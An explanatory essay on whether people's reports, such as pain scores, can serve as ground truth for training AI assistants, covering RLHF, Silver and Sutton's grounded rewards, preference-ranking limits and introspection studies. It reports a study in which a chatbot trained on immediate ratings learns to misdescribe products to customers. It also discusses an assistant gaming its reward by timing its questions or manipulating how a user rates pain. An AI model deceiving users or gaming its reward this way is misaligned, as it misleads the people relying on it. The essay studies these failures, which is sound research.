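# Whether human reports can serve as ground truth for AI systems

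## Ground truth, human reports and the proposal to train on them

In machine learning, ground truth is the record that developers treat as correct when they train or score a system. For example, the developers of a rain-forecasting program might compare its forecasts with readings from a rain gauge and count any disagreement as the program's mistake. The term is a little misleading, because the readings can also be wrong if the gauge leaks or sits under a tree.

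There is no instrument for measuring much of what people want from AI systems. Often only the person who ate the cake can say whether it tasted good, and only the person with the headache can say whether it eased. So it is natural to use people's reports as the record of what happened.

For example, a phone assistant might advise a woman who gets headaches several times a week. At two o'clock she writes that one has started, and the assistant suggests a painkiller and an hour away from the screen. At four it asks her to rate her pain from 0 to 10, and she types 3.

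The *target* is the fact or quantity that the developers want the assistant to track or improve, here her pain. A *report* is a person's statement of what is or was true, including what they felt or observed. The 3 is a report, and she is the *reporter*. If the developers store the 3 and train or score the assistant against it as though it were the pain itself, the 3 is also their ground truth. An *evaluation* is a person's judgment of how good a system's output or action is. A neurologist who gives the two o'clock advice four marks out of five has evaluated the advice without reporting anyone's pain.

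Choosing the target takes care. The developers might care about her pain at four, the fall in pain since two, the part of that fall that the advice caused, or the number of days with a headache this year. The 3 she typed is direct evidence only of her pain at four. She could also report on the fall if the assistant had asked her at two as well. She has no special authority on what the advice caused, because many headaches fade within two hours anyway.

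### Rewards, and how RLHF works

Reinforcement learning is training by trial and error. A system, called an agent, acts in an environment, which is everything it acts on and observes. It receives a number, called the reward, and training makes the actions that led to high rewards more likely. Lambert (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, gives the example of a thermostat that receives a reward of 1 whenever the room is within two degrees of 70°F and 0 otherwise. At first it turns the heater on and off at random, but after many trials it heats the room when it is cold.

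The agent's goal is a high total over time, usually with later rewards counting for less:

r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …

Here r₀ is the current reward, r₁ is the next one, and γ (the discount factor) is a number between 0 and 1. The choice of γ matters for the headache assistant, because next month's headaches count almost as much as this afternoon's when γ is near 1 and hardly at all when it is near 0.

A thermometer can supply the thermostat's reward, but no instrument can supply one for a good answer to a question, and nobody has managed to write a formula for it. Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) uses people's evaluations instead. It starts from a language model that can already follow instructions. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Kaufmann, Weng and colleagues, 2023) treats the following form of RLHF as the most common.

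People look at two pieces of the system's behaviour, such as two answers to the same request, and pick the better one. The developers then train a second model, the reward model, to give every answer a score r, in such a way that the scores predict the picks. The usual link between scores and picks is the Bradley–Terry model:

P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + e^(r(B) − r(A)))

If A and B have equal scores, the model predicts that people will pick each half the time. If A leads by one point, it predicts that they will pick A about 73% of the time, and if A leads by two points, about 88%. The predictions depend only on the gap between scores, so adding ten to every score doesn't change them. Comparisons alone can therefore show which of two pieces of headache advice people liked more, but not whether either would help.

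In the last step, optimisation, reinforcement learning adjusts the language model until its answers score well on the reward model, normally with a penalty for moving far from the starting model. Lambert explains that the penalty is needed because the score is at best a proxy for what people want, and optimising too hard for it makes the model worse at what they want. Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) involves less human feedback than its name suggests. According to Lambert, InstructGPT, the 2022 OpenAI model that set the pattern, used 33,000 prompts to train the reward model and 31,000 for optimisation, during which the reward model graded the answers. RLHF is now one of several stages in training a language model, alongside methods that reward answers a program can check.

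### People as part of the environment

In *Welcome to the Era of Experience*, an April 2025 preprint of a chapter for the book *Designing an Intelligence*, the reinforcement-learning researchers Silver and Sutton argue that AI systems will come to learn mostly from the consequences of their own actions, over months or years, and much less from human text and judgement. They say RLHF relies on *prejudgement*, meaning that a person decides whether an action is good before anyone knows its consequences. They think this limits the system to what that person can appreciate. They propose using *grounded rewards* instead, which measure the effects of an action. For example, a health assistant could learn from resting heart rate and hours of sleep, a language tutor from exam results, and a climate project from carbon dioxide readings.

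Silver and Sutton's programme can use people's statements because it counts people as part of the agent's environment. Sutton said of learning from experience on the Dwarkesh Podcast, "You try things, you see what works. No one has to tell you," but someone does have to tell the agent about a headache. Silver and Sutton note that a dog learns entirely from experience, and that human beings are part of what it experiences. A user can likewise report whether a cake was tasty, how tired she is after exercise or how much her head hurts. Each report can be a grounded reward because it reflects what followed from the recipe, the training plan or the medication. The 3 typed at four o'clock is therefore a grounded reward, whereas the neurologist's four out of five, awarded at two, is prejudgement.

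They conclude from this that an assistant trained on such reports should eventually help people more than one trained on an expert's opinion of proposed recipes and treatments. Their argument rests on the structure of the two signals, and they present no trial of such an assistant.

Any single signal makes a poor master. An assistant that cared only about low pain scores might do very well by recommending that its user stay sedated. Silver and Sutton answer with a reward that changes under the user's guidance, a passage of a few paragraphs that one reader, writing in Econlib's *Introducing Sam's Links*, did not quite follow. It has two levels. At the lower one, a neural network takes in the agent's dealings with the user and the world and turns them into one number. For the goal "improve my fitness" that number might depend on heart rate, sleep and steps. They describe the scheme in words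 only; a toy version for the headache assistant could be

reward = −a × (reported pain) + b × (hours slept) − c × (tablets taken)

with the assistant learning whatever advice makes this total highest while the weights a, b and c stay put. At the upper level the user says now and then how satisfied she is, and the training process shifts the weights so that the advice learned under them leaves her more satisfied. Suppose her pain scores are down and she complains of feeling foggy all day. The weight c on tablets goes up, and the assistant learns afresh against the new reward.

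The proposal is attractive partly because a little human guidance steers a lot of learning. Pain scores and sleep data can arrive every day, and satisfaction ratings once a month. Silver and Sutton also see a safety benefit, since signs of human concern could be used to correct a bad reward function before it does much damage. They acknowledge that there is "no guarantee of perfect alignment". The AI safety researcher Steven Byrnes has objected that a capable system could raise such a reward by manipulating the person.

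Silver and Sutton's proposal thus uses human statements in two ways. The pain score is a report that feeds into one term of the lower-level reward. The user's satisfaction with the assistant is closer to an evaluation, although the user gives it after living with the results. It also takes priority over the lower-level reward. In a footnote, Silver and Sutton say that one can treat the human feedback as the agent's overall objective and the whole lower-level reward as a means of achieving it.

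### Three claims about reports

The claim that human reports can serve as ground truth is ambiguous. It may mean that the reports define the target, that they measure it, or only that they are the best thing available to train on.

According to the *definition claim*, there is no further fact for the report to get wrong. The claim fits preferences best. The woman says she would rather put up with a dull ache than be drowsy at work. If the developers aim to serve whatever she says she prefers, her statement settles the matter. Lambert similarly contrasts asking who is president of the United States, which has a clear right answer, with asking which of two short poems about a goldfish is better, which doesn't. The definition claim still needs a separate rule about which statement counts. Preferences drift, as Lambert points out, and the way an interface displays the options can shift them,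 so on Friday she may say the opposite of what she said on Monday.

On the *measurement claim*, the target exists whether or not anyone describes it. Her head hurts to some degree at four o'clock, the pain helps cause her report of 3, and the report is useful to the extent that it tracks the pain. Some training methods assume this. AIhub's *Learning personalized reward functions with Interaction-Grounded Learning (IGL)* (2023) describes a method in which the user's feedback depends on a reward that the agent never observes, and the agent has to maximise that reward using only the feedback.

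These two claims are easy to confuse. Kaufmann and colleagues limit their survey to work in which human feedback is "the only source of truth about the objective". This sounds like the definition claim, but the natural reading is that feedback is the system's only evidence about an objective that the feedback does not create. They describe the function that developers fit to people's comparisons as a surrogate for the "true reward function", tacitly assuming that both favour the same behaviour. They also allow for a person's answers to be noisy, which is possible only if there is a right answer from which they can deviate.

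The *training claim* is that, among the signals developers can actually collect, human reports produce the assistant that best serves the target. This can be true even if the reports are inaccurate, as long as the alternatives serve worse. The claim is awkward to test. Developers could train one assistant on pain reports and another on, say, sleep data, then compare how much pain each assistant's users end up in. But if the only way to find out is to ask the users, the test assumes the measurement claim is true.

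The headache case shows how the three claims differ. Suppose that at four o'clock the woman's thumb slips and she enters 8. Her pain has not changed, so the report does not define it. But if she slips only once in two hundred entries and otherwise answers with care, her reports may still measure her pain well enough for almost any purpose. In that case, the measurement claim is true even though the definition claim is false.

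Now suppose she says that she prefers a new tablet to her old one. If the developers want to know her preference, her statement defines the target. But it is a poor measure of pain relief, because she may like the new tablet for being small and easy to swallow. Developers who log her statement as evidence that the tablet relieves pain better can go badly wrong. Even when the target is her preferences, her statements are not necessarily the best training signal, because she would delete an assistant that asked her forty times a day which of two options she preferred. The developers might do better to train on the choices she makes unprompted and occasionally ask for her preferences to check the result.

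Human reports can also be worth training on when they are poor measurements. Suppose an assistant asks a user every Sunday for her average pain over the week, and she answers with Thursday in mind because the pain was awful that day. Her answer is a poor measure of the week's average. But if the only other signals are her heart rate and how often she opens the app, and these are even less related to her pain, her answer is still the best signal to train on.

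Accurate reports can still train an assistant to give harmful advice. Suppose every four o'clock report is honest and exactly right, and the assistant learns from each one separately. It will learn that a painkiller nearly always lowers her pain score, and it will recommend one nearly every time. But people who take painkillers on many days of the month can develop more headaches as a result, and by the winter she is worse off. The problem is how the assistant added up the reports. Summed over a year, with γ close to 1, the same reports would include the extra headaches and count against the advice that caused them. Silver and Sutton address this problem by proposing agents that pursue goals over months and years and accept steps that hurt in the short run. This longer time horizon solves the problem only if the later reports are accurate too.

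Their proposal relies on all three claims at different points. The statement that a user's reports "measure the consequence of the agent's actions" is the measurement claim. Their prediction that training on these reports will give better assistance than an expert's prejudgement could is a training claim, and it could be true even if the reports were rather poor measurements, provided the experts' guesses were poorer. The upper level of the scheme comes close to the definition claim, because it treats the user's feedback as the thing to maximise. That is hard to reconcile with their hope that the same feedback will "identify and correct any misalignment". If satisfaction defines the goal, an assistant with a satisfied user cannot be misaligned, whatever is happening to her head. If such an assistant can be misaligned, her satisfaction is also a measurement, open to the same questions as the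 3 she typed at four o'clock.

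## How a report differs from an evaluation in RLHF

A training program could use either the woman's 3 or the neurologist's 4 out of 5 as the reward for the same headache advice. A report like hers differs from the evaluations RLHF collects in what developers ask, when they ask it, what form the answer takes and how the system uses it.

The assistant asks the woman how much her head hurts now. She can answer without judging the advice or even remembering it. In RLHF, developers pay annotators to judge outputs, usually by choosing the better of two answers, which they can do without knowing how anyone's head feels.

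The patient reports her pain two hours after taking the painkiller, when it has had time to work. An RLHF annotator normally chooses between two answers soon after reading them, before anyone has acted on either.

Her answer is a quantity, so if she typed 7 at two o'clock and 3 at four, the assistant can record a fall of four points. The annotator's answer ranks the responses without showing how much better one is than another. The recorded choice is the same whether the better response would spare its reader a week of pain or only has better punctuation.

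In Silver and Sutton's scheme, the 3 she reported goes into the reward for the advice she received. The annotator's pick affects the system only indirectly, through the reward model.

These differences usually occur together, but they don't have to. At four o'clock the assistant could ask whether today's advice helped more than yesterday's, which would give it a ranking made after the consequences. At two o'clock the neurologist could forecast that the pain will be a 3 by four o'clock, which is a quantity given before the consequences. So an objection to the timing of RLHF's feedback may not apply to its form, and vice versa.

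### Does prejudgement cap performance?

Silver and Sutton object mainly to the timing. They say that relying on prejudgement usually puts an "impenetrable ceiling" on what a system can achieve. Their argument takes them only a couple of sentences, and it can be spelled out like this:

1. Raters score an action before anyone knows its consequences, so their scores reflect what they expect of it.
2. Some strategies work better than the raters expect.
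3. Training makes an action more likely only if the raters, or a reward model that imitates them, score it well.
4. So training will pass over the strategies that raters underrate, however long it runs.

Suppose a flickering desk lamp causes the woman's headaches. If an assistant suggested a new lamp, the neurologist might rate the advice one out of five, and training on that rating would discourage the suggestion. Training on her pain scores over the next fortnight would encourage it instead. Silver and Sutton's own example is AlphaZero, which learned chess and Go by playing against itself. It found strategies that changed how people play. If professionals had graded its moves during training, they would presumably have marked down some of the ones they later copied.

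The argument is sound, but the ceiling may be much higher than it seems, because people can often recognise good work that they could not have produced. A mathematician can check a proof she would never have found, and the neurologist might be persuaded about the lamp once the assistant explains the flicker. Raters' ability to recognise good work therefore sets the ceiling, and how much the ceiling matters depends on how well experts can identify good work before the results are known.

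People can sometimes predict outcomes fairly well. *Edustories* (2026) describes a test where education experts read accounts of real classroom cases and predicted how they turned out, with an overall accuracy of 57% to 64%. They correctly identified about 72% of the interventions that had long-term success, and the best expert identified 84%. That expert's errors were mostly failures mistaken for short-term successes. A system trained on such judgements could learn a lot about what works in the long run, although it would also learn some methods that don't work at all.

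Experts seem to do worse at judging new research. In *Predicting Empirical AI Research Outcomes with Language Models* (2025), 25 specialists in language processing predicted which idea in each of 45 pairs of research ideas would score better on a set of benchmarks. Five experts worked on each prediction and spent a combined total of over 45 minutes on it. A system built on language models got 64.4% of the pairs right and beat the experts by a large margin. The exact figure doesn't deserve much weight, because the researchers deliberately chose hard pairs and 64.4% of 45 is only 29.

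The most useful evidence comes from *The Ideation-Execution Gap* (Si, Hashimoto and Yang, 2025), which compared experts' scores for research ideas before and after they were tried. The study randomly assigned ideas to 43 researchers: 19 got an idea written by a human expert and 24 got one written by a language model. Each spent about 100 hours carrying out the project and writing it up. Reviewers who did not know where the ideas came from then scored the finished work. Other reviewers had earlier scored the ideas alone.

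Before anyone ran the projects, reviewers gave the AI ideas an average effectiveness score of 6.00 on a scale from 1 to 10, clearly above the 4.83 for the human ideas. Afterwards, the AI average fell to 4.13, while the human average barely changed, at 4.78. With only 43 projects, the final gap between the two could be chance.

The steady human average may not show that experts can judge ideas of a familiar kind, because an average can hold steady while reviewers get the individual ideas wrong. Si and colleagues found that the early and late scores were only weakly correlated in most cases.

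The reviewers' mistake with the AI ideas was to overrate weak ones, whereas Silver and Sutton's argument is about underrating strong ones. Overrating is arguably worse for training. A system that learned from the early scores would be pushed towards ideas that look good on paper, and it could end up worse than it started, rather than just limited in how far it could improve.

### Feedback before and after the outcome

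*RLHS* (Liang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) found this kind of decline in simulated shopping. The paper is named for its method, reinforcement learning from hindsight simulation, which shows evaluators a likely outcome before asking for feedback. In one scenario, a customer needs a television with 8K resolution, and only the chatbot can see which of three televisions have it. If she rates the chatbot as soon as the conversation ends, her rating depends on the television she expects to get, which depends on what the chatbot told her. So the chatbot can earn a high rating either by finding her a good television or by falsely describing a bad one as good.

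Liang and colleagues define the *foresight value* of a conversation as the benefit the customer expects, given what she believes when it ends. The *hindsight value* is the benefit estimated by a separate world model, a program that predicts what happens after she acts. If this program doesn't take the conversation as input, the chatbot can't improve the predicted outcome by misleading the customer.

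They also prove a result about how much hindsight is enough. Suppose an evaluator sees the first N steps of what followed and chooses between two histories by the Bradley–Terry rule, using total discounted reward as the score. Leaving out everything after step N changes the gap between the two totals by at most

γ^(N+1) × (highest reward − lowest reward) / (1 − γ)

where γ is the discount factor. With rewards between 0 and 1 and γ = 0.9, this is about 3.1 after 10 steps and 0.05 after 50. With γ = 0.99 it takes about 760 steps to get that low. If a step is a day, an assistant that cares about headaches years from now needs about two years of hindsight. The result also assumes that the evaluator sees what really happened and adds it up correctly.

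Liang and colleagues trained two small language models as chatbots. A larger model acted as the customer, predicted the outcomes and gave the feedback. The researchers scored each purchase for what they called true utility. Buying nothing scored 0, and buying a product that failed the customer's requirement scored −1. Buying one that met the requirement scored the lowest price among suitable options divided by the price paid, so the best possible score was 1.

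One chatbot trained on feedback given at the end of the conversation had an average satisfaction rating of 0.97 on a scale from −1 to 1, but its average true utility was −0.71. An average that low is possible only if at least 71% of the customers bought something that failed their requirement. When the chatbot was trained on hindsight feedback instead, its average rating was lower, at 0.41, but its average true utility rose to 0.18. True utility was still 0.12 when the chatbot's own smaller model predicted the outcomes.

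They then tried both kinds of chatbot on 200 people recruited online. Each person shopped for an assigned item, decided whether to buy and rated the chatbot from 1 to 5. Buyers then learned whether the item met the requirement, and everyone rated the chatbot again.

| | Trained on immediate feedback | Trained on hindsight feedback |
|---|---|---|
| First rating | 3.74 | 3.69 |
| Rating after the outcome | 2.65 | 3.71 |
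| True utility | −0.16 | 0.43 |
| Regret rate (choosing to return the item) | 64% | 23% |

The two chatbots received about the same first ratings. For the chatbot trained on immediate feedback, those ratings did not correlate significantly with whether customers got what they needed.

This is good evidence that timing matters, at least when a system can talk people into false expectations. It's weaker evidence about real reports, because the participants never took a television home and used it. They learned whether it met a requirement that the experimenters had given them, and the true utility score depends mostly on that same fact. When someone reports a headache, experimenters have no such fact to reveal or to score the report against. The feedback used in training also came from a language model. Liang and colleagues found that it matched people's majority preferences every time, but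 they checked only ten scenarios.

Hindsight feedback also missed a false claim. In one conversation, the customer wanted a dishwasher with adjustable racks. There were two, at $950 and $770, but the chatbot trained on hindsight said the $950 one was the only option. The customer bought it and it had the racks, so the outcome didn't reveal that the claim was false. Reports after the fact have the same gap, because the woman can report the pain she had on Tuesday but not the pain she would have had with different advice.

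RLHS kept the form of feedback used in ordinary RLHF, with the evaluator choosing between two shops' chatbots. Liang and colleagues changed when the evaluator chose and what it knew by then.

### What rankings leave out

The ranking format causes its own problems, even if every ranking is correct and developers can collect as many as they like. *The Limits of Preference Data for Post-Training* (Zhao, Dai and Awasthi, 2025) gives a small example that adapts easily to headaches.

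Suppose the woman gets three kinds of headache equally often, and the assistant can't tell them apart, so it has to give the same advice every time. The table shows how much each piece of advice is worth to her. Taking a tablet and spending an hour in the dark is a little worse than the right remedy alone, because one of the two is wasted.

| Advice | Tension headache | Sinus headache | Migraine | Total |
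|---|---|---|---|---|
| Take a painkiller | 1 | 1 | 0 | 2 |
| Lie in a dark room | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Do both | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.9 | 2.7 |

Doing both is easily the best policy, but it doesn't rank first for any kind of headache. Zhao and colleagues cite earlier work showing that standard RLHF amounts to a voting rule called the Borda count. Here, an option gets two points for each kind of headache where it ranks first and one point for each where it ranks second. The painkiller gets 4 points, doing both gets 3 and the dark room gets 2. RLHF would therefore choose the painkiller, which does nothing for a migraine.

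Counting the rankings differently doesn't help. Suppose doing both makes her queasy, so it is worth only 0.6, 0.6 and 0.1. Its total is now 1.3, which makes the painkiller the best policy, but every ranking is the same as before. A training method that uses only rankings must lead to the same advice in both situations, so it will be wrong in one of them.

Zhao and colleagues prove a general version. They treat a language model as a set of strategies learned in its initial training, and further training as learning which strategy to use for each request. For any such model and any method that learns only from rankings, there is some goal on which the result falls short of the best achievable by a factor that grows at least as fast as the square root of the number of strategies. This is a worst-case result, and it doesn't establish how often real goals lead to such a shortfall.

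They think this happens in reasoning, for example. Some models backtrack, stopping partway through a problem to check or redo their work. This usually wastes time on any single problem, but it catches mistakes across many problems. Zhao and colleagues took 50 questions and found two correct answers to each, one with backtracking and one without. They asked a language model to pick the better answer as an annotator would, and it chose the direct one in a large majority of cases. Training on those picks would discourage backtracking even though it is useful. Human annotators might choose differently, and they could be told to reward backtracking, but someone would have to know in advance that it is useful.

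Real rankings are noisy, and developers can use that noise to estimate how strongly people prefer one answer to another, but only if they know how the strength of a preference affects the noise. Under the Bradley–Terry model, people pick the better answer more often when its advantage is larger, so developers could work back from the percentages to the size of the advantage. Zhao and colleagues show that rankings can still lead training badly astray under a different but natural assumption, that the chance of picking an answer is proportional to its value.

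Whitfill and Slocum (2025) raise a simpler objection in *Beyond Ordinal Preferences*, which is that the percentage of people who prefer an answer doesn't measure how strongly they prefer it. Nearly everyone will prefer an answer without an obvious spelling mistake to the same answer with one, and accurate medical advice to dangerous advice. Both preferences get close to 100% of the picks, so the model treats them as equally strong. Real datasets also usually contain only one comparison of any two answers, which is too few to estimate a percentage.

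Whitfill and Slocum's remedy is to ask annotators how much an improvement is worth in money. Five annotators priced over 25,000 improvements, and they reported that pricing took 6–10% longer than a plain comparison. When predicting new prices, a model trained on the prices had a squared error about 56% smaller than one trained on the comparisons. That isn't surprising, since it had learned from prices, and the annotators didn't have to pay the amounts they gave. But the result suggests that the prices held information about strength that the comparisons lacked. According to Zhao and colleagues, a small number of value judgements, proportional to the squared logarithm of the number of strategies, is enough in theory to stop the shortfall from growing.

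The woman's pain scores can also show the size of a difference, which is an advantage over picks. But the steps between scores aren't necessarily equal. Whitfill and Slocum make this point about rating scales, where one out of five isn't literally a fifth as good as five out of five. A fall in pain from 9 to 7 may matter far more to her than a fall from 3 to 1. If the assistant averages her scores as they stand, it treats the two falls as equal without anyone having asked her whether they are.

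### Three jobs an annotator can have

So far the annotator's pick has counted as an evaluation, but developers can also collect picks to find something out. Coyne (2026) distinguishes three roles for annotators in *Three Models of RLHF Annotation*. In the *extension* role, they apply the designers' own judgement to cases the designers don't have time for. In the *evidence* role, they help the designers learn either a plain fact or what a community thinks. In the *authority* role, they have the authority to decide what the system should do because they represent the people it affects.

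Which role the designers have in mind affects whom they should recruit and what they should do with the answers:

| Role | Whom to choose | How to check them | How to combine their answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Extension | People who judge as the designers would | Compare them with the designers' own answers | Majority vote is usually enough |
| Evidence about facts | People who know the subject | See whether they agree with each other | Majority vote is usually enough |
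| Evidence about a community's views | A representative sample, or people who know the community well | Don't expect agreement | Keep the percentages |
| Authority | A random, representative group | Don't expect agreement | Whatever rule is fair, perhaps majority rule |

The OpenAI researchers who built InstructGPT wrote that they were aligning it to their own preferences, and they tended to reject applicants who agreed with them less than 75% of the time. Rejecting them makes sense for extension. Coyne places 2022 work by Anthropic researchers under evidence. They let annotators decide what "helpful" and "harmless" meant and did not filter them by agreement. He cites jury learning as an example of authority. In this method, developers choose which groups of annotators should decide a case, and in what proportions.

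Confusing reports with evaluations causes problems. If developers want to know what a community finds offensive but drop every annotator who disagrees with them, the remaining labels will reflect the developers' own views. Vague instructions cause a similar problem. InstructGPT's annotators were told to make sure outputs were "helpful, truthful, and harmless", and Coyne points out that they could have read this as asking for company policy, the public's standards or their own opinion.

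The authority role is the hardest to accept, because the designers choose the questions and can ignore the answers. Coyne agrees that a lone annotator has no special right to decide anything. He thinks a representative group can gain that right if the designers consent to be bound by its decisions, much as governments set up independent agencies.

His roles match the claims about reports fairly well. An annotator who supplies evidence about a fact fits the measurement claim, since the fact holds whether or not she gets it right. An annotator who has authority fits the definition claim, since her group's decision determines the right answer. In the extension role, the annotator's choice is her guess at the designers' opinion.

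### Three borderline cases

A thumbs-up under a chatbot's answer could be either a report or an evaluation, depending on what the developers want to learn from it. Silver and Sutton list "likes" among their grounded signals, and a like is an event in the world. It is a report, and probably a decent one, of whether the user was pleased at that moment. As a measure of whether the answer helped her, it is closer to an evaluation, like the first rating in the shopping experiment, which shoppers gave before they knew what they had bought.

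A programmer who writes "That fixed my bug" is giving a report if she has run the code and watched the error disappear. If she has only read the suggested change and thinks it looks right, she is making a forecast. Even after running the code, she has seen only that the error is gone. She is inferring that the change removed it and that it won't return. Developers can separate these cases by recording whether the program ran before she wrote the message and whether it passed its tests.

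An annotator who marks an answer true has reported how things are, even if no user has acted on the answer. Coyne would put this under evidence about facts. If the answer is that Canberra is the capital of Australia, there's no consequence to wait for, and the annotator only needs to know it or have looked it up. So feedback given before anyone acts on an answer isn't always an evaluation. Feedback given afterward can be one, as when the woman decides after a month that the assistant deserves four stars, which is a well-informed opinion about the assistant.

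### Using reports in RLHF

Developers who want to use reports can still use RLHF. They could ask the woman each evening which of the last two days hurt less and train a reward model on her answers in the usual way. They could also train the reward model to predict her pain scores directly, much as Whitfill and Slocum did with prices.

But the reward model would then grade new advice before she had tried it. Its grade would be a forecast, with the same problem of prejudgement as the neurologist's. If nobody in the data had changed a desk lamp, the model would have little basis for scoring that advice highly. Developers can reduce the problem by letting people try some of the new advice, collecting their reports and retraining the reward model. This is slower than asking annotators, and riskier, since somebody has to take the advice.

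A system rewarded on reports still learns to push them up or down. The assistant gets its reward for a low number whether or not her head hurts less. If it can choose when to ask, it could learn to ask an hour after each tablet, when the pain is mildest, and never in the evening, when the tablet has worn off. Her scores would then fall even though she reported honestly and her days were no better. The assistant might also learn to influence how she rates the same pain. RLHF penalises a model for moving far from its starting point because the reward model's score is only a proxy for what people want, and developers who train on pain scores have the same reason to keep a similar check.

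## The argument that people know best what happened to them

Nobody else can feel the woman's headache. That is the obvious reason for taking her word about it, and Silver and Sutton seem to rely on it when they propose that users report how a cake tasted or how much a headache hurts. They don't spell the reasoning out, but a full version needs four premises:

1. The target is the person's own experience.
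2. She has access to that experience that no observer has.
3. Her report follows the experience as it was when she had it.
4. She expresses it faithfully, on a scale that developers can use.

If all four are true, her report is the best ground truth available. It could still be wrong fairly often, since it only has to be more accurate than anyone else's guess. So a critic who finds mistakes in people's reports still has to show that some other record would serve better, or that the reports are about the wrong thing.

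### When the target isn't an experience

Suppose carbon monoxide from a leaking boiler makes the woman's headaches worse one winter, but an assistant tells her that they come from tension. When it asks how reassured she feels, she truthfully answers 9 out of 10. But the target was a correct diagnosis, and she has no special access to what is causing her headaches, so a gas engineer with a detector knows more about it than she does.

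A student can enjoy every Spanish lesson and still be unable to order a coffee. Her reports of enjoyment are accurate, but they aren't evidence that she has learned any Spanish. Rewarding an AI system for her exam results, as Silver and Sutton suggest, avoids this problem. Developers may still be tempted to use enjoyment ratings because they can collect them every day, while exam results come much less often.

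If a wrong diagnosis matters only because of how she will feel later, her later reports will often count against it. The headaches will go on, and an assistant that adds up her pain over the winter will learn that its reassurance didn't help. But carbon monoxide can kill her, and then she will make no later reports for the assistant to add up.

The reply fails in a case devised by the philosopher Robert Nozick. In *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974), he imagined a machine that could give a person any experiences she liked, such as writing a great novel, while she floated in a tank with electrodes attached to her brain. She would believe the experiences were real, and all her reports would be glowing. Nozick thought most people would refuse to plug in, because they want to do certain things and not merely have the experience of doing them. If he was right, even a lifetime of accurate reports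 can leave out something that matters to the person making them.

The experience machine thought experiment is weaker than it looks, because people may refuse to enter the machine out of attachment to the life they already have. Someone who learned that she had been in the machine all along might well choose to stay. But developers don't have to settle whether anything besides experience ultimately matters. When a student asks for help with Spanish, they know the goal is to improve her Spanish.

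The psychologist Daniel Kahneman and his co-authors Wakker and Sarin, who did much to revive the measurement of pleasure and pain in economics, say in *Back to Bentham?* (1997) that their theory applies only where someone has made a separate value judgement that experience is what counts. That judgement is easy to make about cake. It is harder to make about tiredness after exercise, because a user who wants to get fitter may need to be tired. A headache is somewhere in between, since the woman wants the pain to stop but also wants to protect her liver.

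### Knowing a feeling and knowing its cause

*Telling More Than We Can Know* (Nisbett and Wilson, 1977) is the best-known attack on the idea that people know their own minds. In one of its studies, 52 passers-by chose the best-quality pair from four pairs of nylon stockings. The pairs were identical, but people chose the far-right pair almost four times as often as the far-left pair. When asked for their reasons, nobody mentioned position. When asked directly whether position had made a difference, virtually everyone said no.

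Nisbett and Wilson also describe a 1931 experiment by the psychologist Norman Maier. He hung two cords from a ceiling, too far apart for anyone to hold one and reach the other, and asked people to tie them together. One solution was to fasten a weight to a cord and swing it like a pendulum. When people were stuck, Maier wandered past and set a cord swinging, as if by accident, and they typically found the solution within 45 seconds. Fewer than a third of them mentioned this hint, even after persistent questioning. Everyone who had first seen a useless hint, a weight twirling on a cord, credited that hint and denied that the real one had played any part.

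Nisbett and Wilson argue that when people explain their own thoughts, they can't observe the causes and instead work out a plausible one, as a stranger might. Nisbett and Nancy Bellows tested this idea by having subjects read a file about a woman and judge how likeable, sympathetic, intelligent and flexible she was. They varied five factors in the file, such as whether she was attractive, so they could calculate how much each one changed the judgements. The subjects then estimated how much each factor had influenced them. Observers who had never seen the file guessed each factor's influence from a one-line description.

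| Judgement | Correlation of subjects' estimates with the real effects | Correlation of subjects' estimates with observers' guesses |
|---|---|---|
| Likeable | −0.31 | 0.89 |
| Sympathetic | 0.14 | 0.84 |
| Flexible | 0.11 | 0.77 |
| Intelligent | 0.94 | 0.99 |

The subjects were accurate only about intelligence, and the observers were just as accurate there, with a correlation of 0.98. Everyone knows what is supposed to make a person seem intelligent. Nisbett and Wilson conclude that a correct report is evidence of self-knowledge only if it is more accurate than an outsider's guess. This is a fair test of the premise about access, which is that people have this advantage over outsiders.

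The study provides limited evidence. Each correlation compares only five factors and uses averages across all subjects, so it would miss a few people with real insight into their own unusual reasons. Nisbett and Wilson also admit that they chose many of their situations because they expected people to be wrong, though they add that their own predictions were no better than the subjects' reports.

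Even if we accept these findings in full, they are about causes. When someone with a headache says that her pain is a 3 and that the tablet brought it down, only the second statement is about a cause. Nisbett and Wilson accept that a person knows what her current sensations are, and that she knows more than an observer about her emotions and plans. So one of the most sceptical papers in the field supports taking her word for the pain rating.

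It gives no such support to her explanation of why the pain fell. People with insomnia told researchers that they slept badly because of stress, and overlooked more ordinary causes such as an overheated room. If the woman's desk lamp is behind her headaches, she may still sincerely blame her job. An assistant that stores "stress" as the true cause has learned only her theory, and would do better to have her change the lamp for two weeks and compare the pain scores.

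### Choice blindness

Johansson, Hall and colleagues (2005) used a card trick to catch individual people giving false reasons for their choices, in *Failure to detect mismatches between intention and outcome*. They showed 120 people 15 pairs of photographs of women's faces and asked them to point to the more attractive face in each pair. For three of the pairs, the experimenter secretly handed over the photograph the participant had rejected and asked why they had chosen it.

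People noticed only 46 of 354 such swaps at the time, or 13%. Including swaps they said afterwards that they had noticed brought the total to no more than 26%. Even when the faces were noticeably different and people had unlimited time to choose, they caught at most 27% at the time.

People explained choices they hadn't made as confidently and in as much detail as the ones they had. Some gave reasons that could only apply to the face they had rejected, such as dark hair when they had picked a blonde. Others gave what must have been their original reason, such as a smile, though the woman they were now shown wasn't smiling. Johansson told the British Psychological Society's digest that interviews afterwards had ruled out the possibility that people had noticed the trick and were too polite to mention it.

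The same trick works with flavours, which are closer to Silver and Sutton's cake example. In *Magic at the Marketplace* (2010), people chose between two jams or two teas. The researchers then switched the contents of the containers before people sampled their choice again and explained it. People detected no more than a third of the switches overall, and no more than half even when the flavours were as different as cinnamon-apple and bitter grapefruit.

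Someone who tastes the grapefruit jam and calls it bitter is right about how it tastes to her, even though she wrongly believes she chose it a minute earlier. The experiments therefore cast doubt on people's explanations of their preferences, and on their comparisons between something present and something remembered, rather than on whether they know what they like. An assistant that asks whether today's cake was better than last week's is asking for such a comparison. It could instead ask the user to rate each cake while eating it, and compare the ratings itself.

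Some evidence suggests that people can be wrong about a feeling itself. Nisbett and Wilson describe an experiment by Philip Zimbardo and colleagues in which people received painful electric shocks while learning something, then went through it all again. The experimenters gave some of them a good reason for the second round and others a poor one, little more than curiosity. The people given the poor reason learned faster the second time and showed a weaker skin response to the shocks, but they didn't report significantly less pain than the others.

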